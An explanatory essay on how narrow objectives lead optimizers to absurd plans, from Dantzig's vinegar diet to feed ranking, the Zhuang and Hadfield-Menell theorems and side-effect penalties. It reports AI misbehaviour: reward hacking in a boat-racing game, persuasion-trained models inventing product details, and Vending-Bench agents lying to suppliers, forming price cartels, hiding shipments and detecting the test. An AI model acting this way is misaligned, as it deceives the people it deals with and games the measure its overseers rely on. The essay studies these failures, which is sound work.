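# How a recommendation system with a narrow objective and unchecked inputs comes to propose absurd plans

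## How a recommendation system turns a goal and data into a plan

A recommendation system is a program that searches through possible plans or items, scores them by one measure, such as cost, number of clicks or estimated chance of winning, and proposes the best-scoring ones to a person who decides. These programs schedule airline crews, order social media posts, suggest chess moves and write travel itineraries. Most of their proposals are sensible. Occasionally the best-scoring plan is one that no sane person would carry out, and nothing in the output distinguishes it from the sensible ones. One example small enough to examine in detail is a diet that the mathematician George Dantzig computed for himself in the early 1950s.

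### Dantzig's diet

Dantzig devised linear programming in 1947 while working on planning methods for the US Air Force. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. The first large test of the simplex method, his technique for solving linear programs, was a problem the economist George Stigler had posed in 1945, which was to find the cheapest way for a person to meet nine nutritional requirements from a list of 77 foods. Dantzig (1990) recalled in *The Diet Problem* that nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 man-days on it and arrived at $39.69 a year in 1939 prices, 24 cents less than Stigler had managed with a shortcut. Stigler's menu included 285 pounds of dried navy beans and 111 pounds of cabbage a year. Garille and Gass (2001), in *Stigler's Diet Problem Revisited*, quote his warning that nobody recommends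 such diets.

Dantzig did intend to eat his. He had moved to the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, and his doctor had told him to lose weight. Money was no concern, but hunger was, so he set out to maximize the feeling of being full. As a measure of fullness he took the weight of a food minus the weight of the water in it. He kept the nutritional requirements, capped the diet at 1,500 calories a day, and fed data on more than 500 foods into RAND's IBM 701 computer. In symbols, with xⱼ the amount of food j, wⱼ its weight per unit, hⱼ the water in that weight, kⱼ its calories and aᵢⱼ its content of nutrient i, the program looked roughly like this:

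maximize Σⱼ (wⱼ − hⱼ) xⱼ

subject to Σⱼ kⱼ xⱼ ≤ 1,500, Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ ≥ bᵢ for every nutrient i, and xⱼ ≥ 0

His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought he was crazy. People solve models to get schedules for others to follow, Fulkerson objected, not for themselves.

On the first evening, Dantzig read the result to his wife Anne over the telephone. She found most of the list "a bit weird but conceivable". The last item was 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food, ran the program again, and got a diet with 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four of them in a cup of hot water, had to spit it out, and set a maximum of three. The next menu included two pounds of bran a day, which Anne thought would kill him before he reached the hospital. When he limited the bran, the program returned almost the same menu, with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of the bran. Anne then wrote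 her own diet, using some ideas from the computer's menus, and Dantzig lost 22 pounds.

He told this story nearly forty years later, for laughs, so the exact quantities may be wrong. The faults that produced them are clear enough, and they differ from one another.

The plan included vinegar because of a data error. Dantzig's source listed it as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so all of its weight counted as filling. Once the nutritional requirements are met, the best use of the remaining calories is the food with the most dry weight per calorie. Suppose that 100 grams of vinegar have 20 calories and 5 grams of dry matter. That is 0.25 grams per calorie, about the same as a potato with 20 grams of dry matter and 80 calories. If the water is entered as zero, vinegar rises to 5 grams per calorie, while bran, with 90 grams and 200 calories, stays at 0.45. Even then, 1,500 calories would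 allow only 7.5 kilograms of vinegar, or about two gallons. For the plan to reach 500 gallons within that limit, the table must also have listed vinegar at no more than 3 calories a gallon, unless the number was exaggerated in the retelling.

The bouillon cubes got into the plan because Dantzig's requirements set no upper limit on salt; he reports no wrong entry in this case. When he asked his doctor why there was no limit, the doctor said none was necessary, because "most people had enough sense not to consume too much." Nobody had written the limit down because everyone knew it. Dantzig traces the use of upper bounds on variables in linear programming to this episode.

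The system recommended molasses because he had capped bran. The two foods apparently had similar nutritional contents, and the cap did not change the reason bran had scored well, so the system chose the nearest substitute. A cap corrects only one food, and the cards listed more than 500.

All of these relied on a measure that only loosely tracks fullness and on the assumption, presumably wrong even as an approximation, that a second pound of bran fills a person as much as the first. At one of Dantzig's early talks, the statistician Harold Hotelling had raised the more general objection that the world is not linear. John von Neumann answered for Dantzig that one should use the method only where its axioms hold. In *Linear Programming* (2002), Dantzig conceded that Hotelling was right but added that systems of linear inequalities approximate most of the relations that practical planners meet.

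### The parts of the system

Dantzig's program had every part that a recommendation system needs. The *options* were all possible amounts of the 500 foods. The *inputs*, the data that the system takes as given, were the food tables and the nutritional requirements. The *model* is the set of rules or learned function that the system uses to predict a plan's effects. Here it was the rule that fullness, calories and nutrients add up in proportion to the amount eaten. The *objective* is the quantity that the program maximizes or minimizes. Dantzig wanted fullness, which no table lists, so he used dry weight as a *proxy*, a measurable substitute. The *constraints*, such as the calorie cap, are limits that a plan must meet whatever its score. The *optimizer*, here the simplex method, searches for the highest score. The *operator* is the person who accepts, changes or rejects the result, a job that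 George and Anne Dantzig shared. The brine in the cup was a *side effect*, a consequence that mattered to the eater but was not part of the objective.

The explicit objective is the newest of these parts. According to Dantzig (1981), in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, military planners had none until 1947 and instead followed ad hoc ground rules issued by people in authority. They had no practical way to compute which plan best met an objective. There are 70! ways to assign 70 men to 70 jobs, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰, and a machine that had checked a billion assignments every second since the big bang would still not be done. For linear programs, the simplex method finds a best plan without checking them all. It starts at one corner of the set of permitted plans, keeps moving to a neighboring corner with a better score, and stops when no neighbor is better. The final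 corner scores at least as well as every other permitted plan, including those the method never examined.

Once Dantzig had a working method, he replaced the ground rules with an objective. He later counted this among his main contributions, though a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) cautions against crediting him with the concept itself. Ground rules are crude, but they come from experienced people and can reflect knowledge that nobody has to spell out or justify. When an objective replaces them, that knowledge is lost unless someone adds it back as a constraint. Dantzig did this one food at a time when he capped bouillon and bran.

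### The same parts in feeds, games and itineraries

The social network X released the code that ranks its "For You" feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The options are recent posts from accounts that the user follows, plus posts that a similarity search retrieves from the rest of the network. The main input is the user's own record of likes, replies and shares. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and it estimates for every candidate post the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, block its author, report it and so on. The documentation from X (2026) gives the objective as a weighted sum:

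score = Σ weight × P(action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Filters serve as the constraints. They remove duplicates, posts with muted keywords, posts by blocked authors and, after the ranking, spam and violent material. The optimizer sorts the posts by score and keeps the top few. The user is the operator, but can do little more than read a post or scroll past it. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system, much as Dantzig did in 1947 with his own hand-written rules. Some such rules remain. One of them, which resembles the cap on bran, lowers the score of further posts by the same author to keep the feed varied.

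Game-playing programs fit the scheme closely. Von Neumann told Dantzig in October 1947 that he suspected linear programs and the games in his own theory were the same mathematical problem. In a game program, the options are sequences of moves, the input is the current position, and the model is the rules of the game or a learned estimate of where a move leads. The objective is points or *win probability*, the system's estimate of the chance that a plan succeeds, where success is all or nothing. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes how OpenAI rewarded a learning program with the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The program learned to score highly by spinning in circles around the targets that gave points, and it did not finish the race. This is called *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured score without achieving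 what the score was meant to measure. That program steered the boat itself, whereas a program that suggests moves has the same parts but adds a player who can refuse them.

Language-model planners fit Dantzig's design less neatly. Someone asks for five days in a city within a certain budget, and the planner looks up flights and hotels and writes an itinerary. The inputs are the request and the retrieved records, the constraints are the budget, dates and opening hours, and the model, in the sense used here, is whatever the language model has learned about how trips go. But such a planner often writes a single plan and never ranks alternatives, so its objective is the one set by the language model's training. Other planners draft many itineraries, and a separate program keeps the one it rates highest. This is called *best-of-N selection*, and it matches Dantzig's design much better. Claims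 about the effects of search apply less certainly to planners that write only one draft.

### What makes a plan absurd

A plan is absurd if it violates something that any competent person in that setting would take for granted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward includes only what someone put there. A person hired under a contract that also doesn't mention vases would walk around it, because law and custom add what contract lawyers call *implied terms*. She expects to pay for the vase, lose her job, or at least feel bad if she breaks it.

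Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that what people take for granted varies with the setting. Nobody minds a broken vase if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, but those patients may mind very much if the vase is sacred to them. So the definition of absurdity has to refer to a competent person who knows the circumstances, rather than to a fixed list of forbidden things.

Three other kinds of plan can disappoint people without being absurd. An expensive or slow plan uses more money or time than people hoped but breaks nothing they rely on, such as a slimming diet of fresh fish at triple the price. An unlucky plan was sound given what anyone could know but turned out badly, as when a storm ruins a flight connection with two hours to spare. By contrast, a competent person who understands an absurd plan can fault it before anyone carries it out. An unfamiliar plan is one nobody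 would have thought of, and it may be excellent. Anne Dantzig's "weird but conceivable" is a fair description of that category, and she kept some of what she found there. Stigler's beans and cabbage are a borderline case, because a person could live on them but hardly anyone would agree to.

It can take work to understand a plan well enough to see what is wrong with it. A plan that calls for 500 gallons of vinegar is obviously ridiculous, but Dantzig apparently did not find 200 bouillon cubes equally ridiculous, since he tested how many he could drink.

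Researchers who test language-model planners measure stated and unstated requirements separately. *TravelPlanner* (2024), a set of trip-planning tasks, distinguishes the hard constraints that a user states, such as a budget, from "commonsense constraints" that go unstated, such as having somewhere to sleep. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) treats commonsense constraints as feasibility rules that hold whether or not the request mentions them.

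Current planners handle the stated part far better. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language-model agents on 800 trip-planning tasks, using a synthetic database and fixed scoring rules. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, produced a fully correct trip on 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks, while the median agent did so on 6.6%. GPT-5.6 invented no flight, hotel or attraction on 94.9% of tasks. Yet it missed unstated needs, such as facilities for children or disabled guests, on 53.7% of the tasks where such needs applied. Its next most common fault, leaving too little time to travel between places, occurred on 13.3%. The 53.7% does not measure how often plans are absurd, since a hotel that lacks one useful facility is a worse choice but not an absurd one. The test also included only one leading closed model. Still, the results suggest that systems that read ordinary English, and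 were presumably trained on a great deal of common sense, often miss needs that people assume but don't state.

### The argument in four premises

The diet program went wrong in ways that seem general, and one can set them out as an argument:

1. The objective leaves out something that people care about.
2. The system searches many options and returns the one with the highest score.
3. The scores contain errors, some from the model and some from the inputs.
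4. The operator judges the plan largely by how it reads and by its score.

Therefore a recommended plan can be absurd, overrated and approved, all at once.

Leaving something out of the objective does little harm on its own. A cook who cares only about filling people up still serves ordinary dinners, because she chooses among dinners she knows. But a wide enough search will tend to find any plan that scores even slightly better by sacrificing something the objective leaves out, and there is a theorem showing this for some settings. The first two premises together therefore lead to the absurd plan.

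When a program picks the highest of many imperfect scores, it favors options whose errors raise their scores, so the winning plan tends to be worth less than its score. This is why, in a table of 500 foods, one with a mistaken zero ended up on the dinner menu. Newer systems have their own sources of such errors. In *VeriTrip* (2026), another travel-planning test, the agents accepted plausible details without verifying them and built them into the final itinerary.

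Such a system can propose absurd plans, but how often it does depends on how strongly each premise holds. Good constraints may cover most of what the objective omits. A planner that drafts only one itinerary is less likely to choose a plan because an error raised its score. Above all, an attentive operator can stop a bad plan however high it scores.

This happened at RAND, where the fourth premise was false. Dantzig and his wife looked at the amounts, and he was the one who would have to eat them. Fulkerson's objection describes the more common arrangement, in which some people solve the model, others live with the plan, and the person who approves it may do neither.

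## What a narrow objective leaves out

Most things an objective leaves out are not harmed. The ones at risk take up resources that the optimizer could use to improve its score. In 2014, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values, and that people may care a great deal about one of those variables.

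A program can push something to an extreme when its objective leaves that thing out. Suppose a program plans a delivery driver's day and counts only the parcels delivered. Each parcel takes five minutes, and the driver currently takes an hour's break. Shortening the break by five minutes raises the score by one parcel, and so does each further five-minute cut. A human dispatcher would stop somewhere, because rest matters more as less of it remains. In the program's score, rest is worth zero however little is left, so the program keeps cutting until the break is gone or reaches a legal minimum that someone has entered as a constraint. The score also omits the color of the van, but the program leaves that alone because repainting the van frees no time.

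### Two theorems about omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when giving a system an incomplete objective leaves people worse off. In its model, the world has L attributes, and utility, U, measures how good the whole state of the world is for people. U rises with every attribute. The world must stay within a resource limit, C ≤ 0, and C also rises with every attribute, so increasing any of them uses resources. Each attribute k cannot fall below a floor, bₖ. The designer writes an objective that mentions only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. From some initial state, the system gradually changes the world to make the objective as high as possible, always staying within the resource limit.

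By Theorem 1, if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. To see why, suppose the system has settled with some omitted attribute k still above its floor. Because C rises with every attribute, lowering k a little would free some resources, which the system could use to raise a mentioned attribute j. The new state would be permitted and score higher, which contradicts the assumption that the system had settled.

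The theorem does not establish how bad the floor is. If the driver's break cannot go below 45 minutes, cutting it to 45 minutes may be acceptable, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may even be optimal.

Theorem 2 states that for any level of utility u, however low, maximizing the objective must bring utility down to u or below if the floor on even one omitted attribute is low enough. The theorem covers any continuous objective that rises with the attributes it mentions, but it requires that, for every u, the set of permitted states with utility of at least u be *compact*. Roughly, this means that nobody can push the world indefinitely in any direction without making it either impossible or worse than u.

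The proof repeats the earlier argument. Compactness guarantees that one of the permitted states with utility of at least u has the highest objective. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly from that state and raising a mentioned one increases the objective further. The highest objective over all permitted states is therefore greater than the highest at utility u or above, so a system that keeps increasing the objective must eventually bring utility below u. The floor must be low enough to allow this decrease in the omitted attribute.

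Diminishing returns can satisfy the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by the resources that the increase uses. Compactness holds if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, if sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as an attribute grows, and if the resource cost of each further unit stays above some positive minimum. Without diminishing returns, the conclusion can fail. If people valued revenue and well-being equally, and one unit of either could always buy one unit of the other, a system could keep trading well-being for revenue indefinitely without making anyone worse off. Few people would describe their own preferences that way, so diminishing returns are a fairly natural assumption. Claims of arbitrarily large losses still need care,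 because real attributes have finite minimums. A driver cannot rest for less than zero minutes, for example, although getting no rest is already harmful.

### A feed with four attributes

The paper's example is a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D, and their squares may sum to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only A and B in the objective.

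Suppose that the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue, and that no attribute can fall below zero. The starting point and the floor are illustrative and don't come from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Suppose also that the system raises A and B together, lowers C and D by equal amounts, and always uses the whole budget.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Objective (A + B) | Utility |
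| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Up to (5, 5, 5, 5), the designers are right to be pleased, because the objective has risen fivefold and people are better off. After that, utility falls while the objective keeps climbing, and the objective doesn't show when the fall begins. At the start, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by a seventh as much, but at (7, 7, 1, 1) it reduces diversity by seven times as much. The last 1% increase in the objective, from 14 to 14.14, accounts for nearly a third of utility's total fall from its peak.

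The loss here is modest, and lowering the floor would not increase it, because the square of a negative number also counts against the budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the feed as an instance of Theorem 2, but it falls outside the theorem, which requires resource use to rise with every attribute at all levels. The example still shows how a gain turns into a loss, which is the more common worry in practice.

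### Language models that pursue one number

The theorems describe a system that maximizes its objective. Real systems rarely do that, and language models also keep tendencies from their earlier training. In two recent sets of experiments, researchers gave language models a single number to pursue and recorded what else changed.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them as 20 simulated people, each with a different persona. One training method taught the model to imitate the message that the majority preferred. The other, which El and Zou call text feedback, also taught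 it to predict the audience's comments. Neither method directly rewarded accuracy. GPT-4o then checked for various kinds of harm in messages about new items, which were drawn from a set of 1,024 for each task.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how many percentage points the trained model's win rate against its untrained version is above 50%, which would be a tie. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

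| Task and model | Gain | Harm checked | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | +0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

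A trained model advertised a watch case as soft and flexible silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not penalize the seller for inventing details. In a post about a bombing in Quetta, a trained model gave the death toll as 80, while the article had said at least 78. El and Zou also checked for populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behavior in the posts, and both rose in both models. Across five checks, two models and two training methods, 18 of the 20 rates rose. The two that fell were both for Llama's disinformation on social media.

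Most of these changes are small. If each model wrote one pitch per product, Qwen's rise in misrepresentation amounts to about four extra pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. El and Zou averaged three runs, but they repeated only the checking, not the training. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from about 17 posts to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Llama's fell on the same check from about 80 posts to 57, a change that is also too large to ignore. The abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than it was by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which came from different training methods. The sales gain carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou tested, with participants preferring the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

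The second set of experiments lasts longer and gives the model more choices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which a language model manages a vending machine. The first version, *Vending-Bench* (2025), measured whether models could reliably carry out a long series of simple tasks. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, the model gets $500 and one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices, handles complaints and pays a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers try to cheat it. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be judged "solely" on its bank account balance at the end. Honesty toward suppliers, refunds for customers and fair competition do not count toward the score. In a variant called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

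In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ended its year with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It also colluded on prices and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds, according to a list of misconduct from Andon Labs, quoted by Inc. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the model directed rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later, and that its cartel raised the price of bottled water to $3.

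The later results are more varied. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs for each of three newer models. The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By that standard, all three lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and got the lower price. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

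Lying was profitable in that negotiation over soda, but across models, earnings and misconduct are only loosely related. GPT-6 Astra earned the most, $15,515 on average, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 earned $11,182 alone and proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, never took part in it, and earned $9,235. The earlier Opus 4.8 better fits the idea of a trade-off. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it formed fewer cartels than the models before it, the testers found none of the earlier deception, and it earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then reported that deceptive negotiating had returned in Claude Fable 5, which also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Before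 GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also proposed a minimum price to its rivals in one Arena test and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

These runs compare different models under the same instructions, so they cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of each model's training. They show that a narrow objective does not rule out lies and cartels, and that some models resort to them. It is unclear whether a model would do the same to a real supplier, partly because some models recognize that the supplier is simulated and may see no harm in lying to it. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology press, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the simulation and recalled details of the paper that describes it. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, placed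 only small orders, and came twelfth.

### When an omission does little harm

GPT-6 Astra's result illustrates an objection to the theory. The theorems assume that every attribute draws on the same limited resources, so that less of one always allows more of another. But many attributes improve together. A shorter delivery route saves fuel and also reduces pollution, even if the objective doesn't include pollution. An honest buyer may keep good suppliers for longer. For such attributes, a narrow objective is harmless or even helpful. However, two attributes that ordinarily improve together can stop doing so when someone optimizes hard for one of them. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For example, shorter routes usually pollute less, but the shortest one may pollute more because it runs through stop-and-go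 traffic in the city center. So the objection limits how often premise 1 leads to trouble, but designers can't tell whether a narrow objective is safe just by checking how the attributes have moved together in the past.

A related objection is that people seldom push an objective to its maximum, and that moderate optimization usually helps. The feed supports this, since utility does not fall back to its starting level of 16 until the objective reaches 99% of its maximum, and stopping any earlier would have left people better off. But this depends on the feed's lopsided start. If it begins at (5, 5, 5, 5), the first step makes people worse off. An optimizer has more to offer where people have neglected the things it measures than where they have already spent years balancing those things against everything else.

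Every usable objective is incomplete, so incompleteness alone cannot explain why some recommendations are absurd and most are not. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell regard a complete statement of preferences as impractical, if not impossible. An objective based on a bank balance omits honesty, and an all-or-nothing objective such as winning a game omits even the size of the win. Premise 1 is therefore true of nearly every system and predicts little on its own. To predict anything about a given omission, a designer also has to know whether what was left out competes with something in the objective and how far it can fall before anything stops it. Designers can often find out both without writing down everything people value.

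### Constraints, penalties and revised objectives

The most direct remedy is to add a constraint for each omission that someone notices. In the model, this raises the minimum value of an omitted attribute. If the feed's designers require diversity to be at least 4, the system still drives well-being to zero, but utility at the highest objective value rises from 14.1 to 17.0. Requiring both attributes to be at least 4 raises utility to 19.7, close to the best possible. So constraints can recover most of the loss if they cover the right attributes.

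Under Theorem 1, an omitted attribute still ends at its floor, so the minimum that a designer meant as a safeguard becomes the level people get. A driver guaranteed a 30-minute break will get exactly 30 minutes. The system also exploits whatever is still unconstrained, as when Dantzig capped bran and got molasses instead. Opus 5.5 avoided the cartels of Opus 5 but continued to deceive suppliers and refuse refunds, which looks similar, though the cause may be different. A constraint works only if the system can check it, so enforcing a floor under community well-being requires measuring it. Stating the limit in words does not solve this. El and Zou found the rise in harmful messages even though they had explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful.

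Side-effect penalties are meant to protect things that nobody has listed. In the ideal version, the system holds every omitted attribute exactly where it was. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in a suitable objective is then a real gain, since nothing else has changed. But holding these attributes fixed can also prevent improvement. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being take up 98 of the 100 units in the budget. If both must stay at 7, the sum of revenue and engagement cannot rise, and utility remains at 16, although 20 is possible.

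The ideal version also requires the system to know what the omitted attributes are, which was the original problem. Practical penalties use a substitute. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *relative reachability* in 2018. It penalizes an action for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if the system had done nothing:

penalty = average over all states x of max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x))

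Here, s is the current state, b is the baseline state that inaction would have produced, and R(s, x) is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when it takes fewer steps to get from s to x. If a robot breaks a vase, every state with an intact vase becomes unreachable, so the penalty is large even if the designers never mentioned vases. The penalty for pushing a box aside is small because the robot can push it back.

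The penalty compares the world with a baseline, and two choices of baseline cause problems. If the baseline is the world's initial state, a robot may stop people from changing anything, for example by taking a dish off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, a robot that has earned its reward for rescuing a vase from the belt may put the vase back, because it would have broken without the rescue. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

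*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020, replaces states with goals. The system keeps a set of auxiliary goals and estimates how well it could pursue each of them after an action a, compared with after doing nothing:

penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ is the total reward the system could expect if it pursued goal i from then on. Because the penalty uses the absolute value, it also covers gains in ability, which discourages the system from acquiring power it does not need. The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble human values. In small grid worlds, even randomly generated goals were enough for the system to finish its tasks while avoiding the side effects researchers tested for.

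Both penalties need a weight relative to the main objective. The system does nothing if the weight is too high and breaks the vase if it is too low. The penalties also measure side effects by what the system could still do afterward, so they can miss harm to people that doesn't affect those options. A vending agent that tells one supplier a false price can still buy from all the others. Its options have hardly changed, so neither penalty is likely to discourage the lie.

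The remaining remedy is to keep changing the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let a person inspect the world at regular intervals and either issue a new objective or switch the system off. Without further assumptions this guarantees nothing, because before the first inspection the system might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. They therefore assume the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when it puts the freed resources to use, and prove that an objective made of the J most sensitive attributes then improves utility for at least a short distance. In the feed, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1 divided by twice its value. It starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two, so the designers picked the right pair. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the best state the budget allows, all four sensitivities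 are 0.1, so no pair has priority and the person should switch the system off.

Stopping at that point requires someone to notice it, since the objective is at 10 and could still rise to 14.14. That person has to judge diversity and well-being independently of the objective, but only well enough to rank them against the rest. People who can't put a number on well-being may still notice when they start to lack it. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to react. This is hard with a feed, because clicks arrive within seconds and a community's decline may take months to show.

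With a single plan, such as a diet or an itinerary, the operator can read it, add what is missing and run the program again before anyone acts on it, as Dantzig did with his menus. This takes little effort if the omission shows in the plan itself, as it did when Dantzig's menu listed bouillon cubes. Invented details in a sales pitch are harder to catch because the pitch does not mark them as invented.

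## What a win probability rewards when ahead and when behind

A win probability leaves out the margin of victory and what it took to win, though it can seem complete because a player wants to win. It counts a win by half a point the same as a win by fifty. The effect of these omissions depends on whether the program is ahead or behind.

### The chance that a margin exceeds zero

Let M be the final margin, one side's score minus the other's. The win probability W is the chance that M is greater than zero. Suppose that under a given plan M follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the plan's spread. Subtracting μ from M and dividing by σ gives a standard normal variable Z, so

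W = P(M > 0) = P(Z > −μ/σ) = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Because Φ always rises with z, the program ranks plans by the ratio μ/σ, and nothing else about them counts.

| Plan | Mean margin | Spread | Mean ÷ spread | Win probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead, cautious | +3 | 4 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Ahead, ambitious | +5 | 10 | 0.5 | 69% |
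| Behind, steady | −5 | 5 | −1 | 16% |
| Behind, reckless | −20 | 25 | −0.8 | 21% |

When the mean margin is positive, a smaller spread raises the ratio of mean to spread, so the program picks the cautious plan and gives up two points on average. When the mean is negative, a larger spread brings the ratio closer to zero, so the program picks a more variable plan that loses by 20 points on average over one that loses by 5. The ratio also determines how much expected margin the program will give up to change the spread. At a win probability of 97.7%, the ratio is 2, and the program will give up as many as two points of margin to remove one point of spread. At 16%, the ratio is −1, and the program will give up as much as one point of margin to add one point of spread.

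The reckless plan loses by more than 30 points about one time in three, while the steady plan almost never does. In a board game, losing by that much is no worse than losing by one point. But if the margin is a firm's assets minus its debts, the creditors bear the loss.

A player can win more often by controlling the spread of possible scores, even when every plan has the same average score. The mathematics magazine Chalkdust demonstrates this with a coin game of ten turns. On each turn the player flips up to ten fair coins, gaining a point for every head and losing one for every tail, while the opponent collects half a point a turn and finishes with 5. The player's expected score is zero under any strategy. Flipping all 100 coins wins 31% of games. The best strategy is to gamble heavily when behind and stop at 6 or more, which wins 51%. The average score is still zero, so if the won games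 end at 6 or above, the lost games must end below −6 on average, more than 11 points behind the opponent.

### When every plan looks nearly certain

An extra point of expected margin raises the win probability less as a game becomes more one-sided. If the final margin has a standard deviation of 10 points, one more expected point in an even game raises the win probability from 50% to 54%. When the win probability is already 99.9%, the expected lead is about 31 points, and one more point raises the probability only to 99.93%.

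A program that estimates W from simulated games must detect that difference through sampling noise. With n independent simulations, the standard error of the estimate is √(W(1 − W)/n). For 10,000 simulations, this is 0.5 percentage points at 50% and about 0.03 at 99.9%. The noise shrinks near certainty, but the effect of one point of margin on W shrinks much more, from eight standard errors to about one. If two plans near 99.9% differ by one point of margin, the program picks the worse one about one time in four. Among dozens of plans that differ by less than a point, its choice is nearly arbitrary. The same is true near 0%.

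Many games reach this region simply by nearing their end, when little can still change. A lead of 3 points gives a win probability of 62% when the spread is 10, and 99.9% once the spread has fallen to 1. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) describes this drift in games whose expected score stays almost constant. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, compare the problem to the "vanishing gradient" in neural network training, where the signal that should guide learning becomes too small to be useful.

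### AlphaGo with a lead

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. White moves second and gets bonus points called *komi*, usually 7.5 under Chinese rules, and the half point rules out a draw. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues, explains that Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between. Its value network, a neural network, learned to predict the winner from a board position. During a game, AlphaGo simulated many continuations, averaged their evaluations for each possible move, and played the move that the simulations had visited most. Neither the reward nor the evaluations took the size of the win into account.

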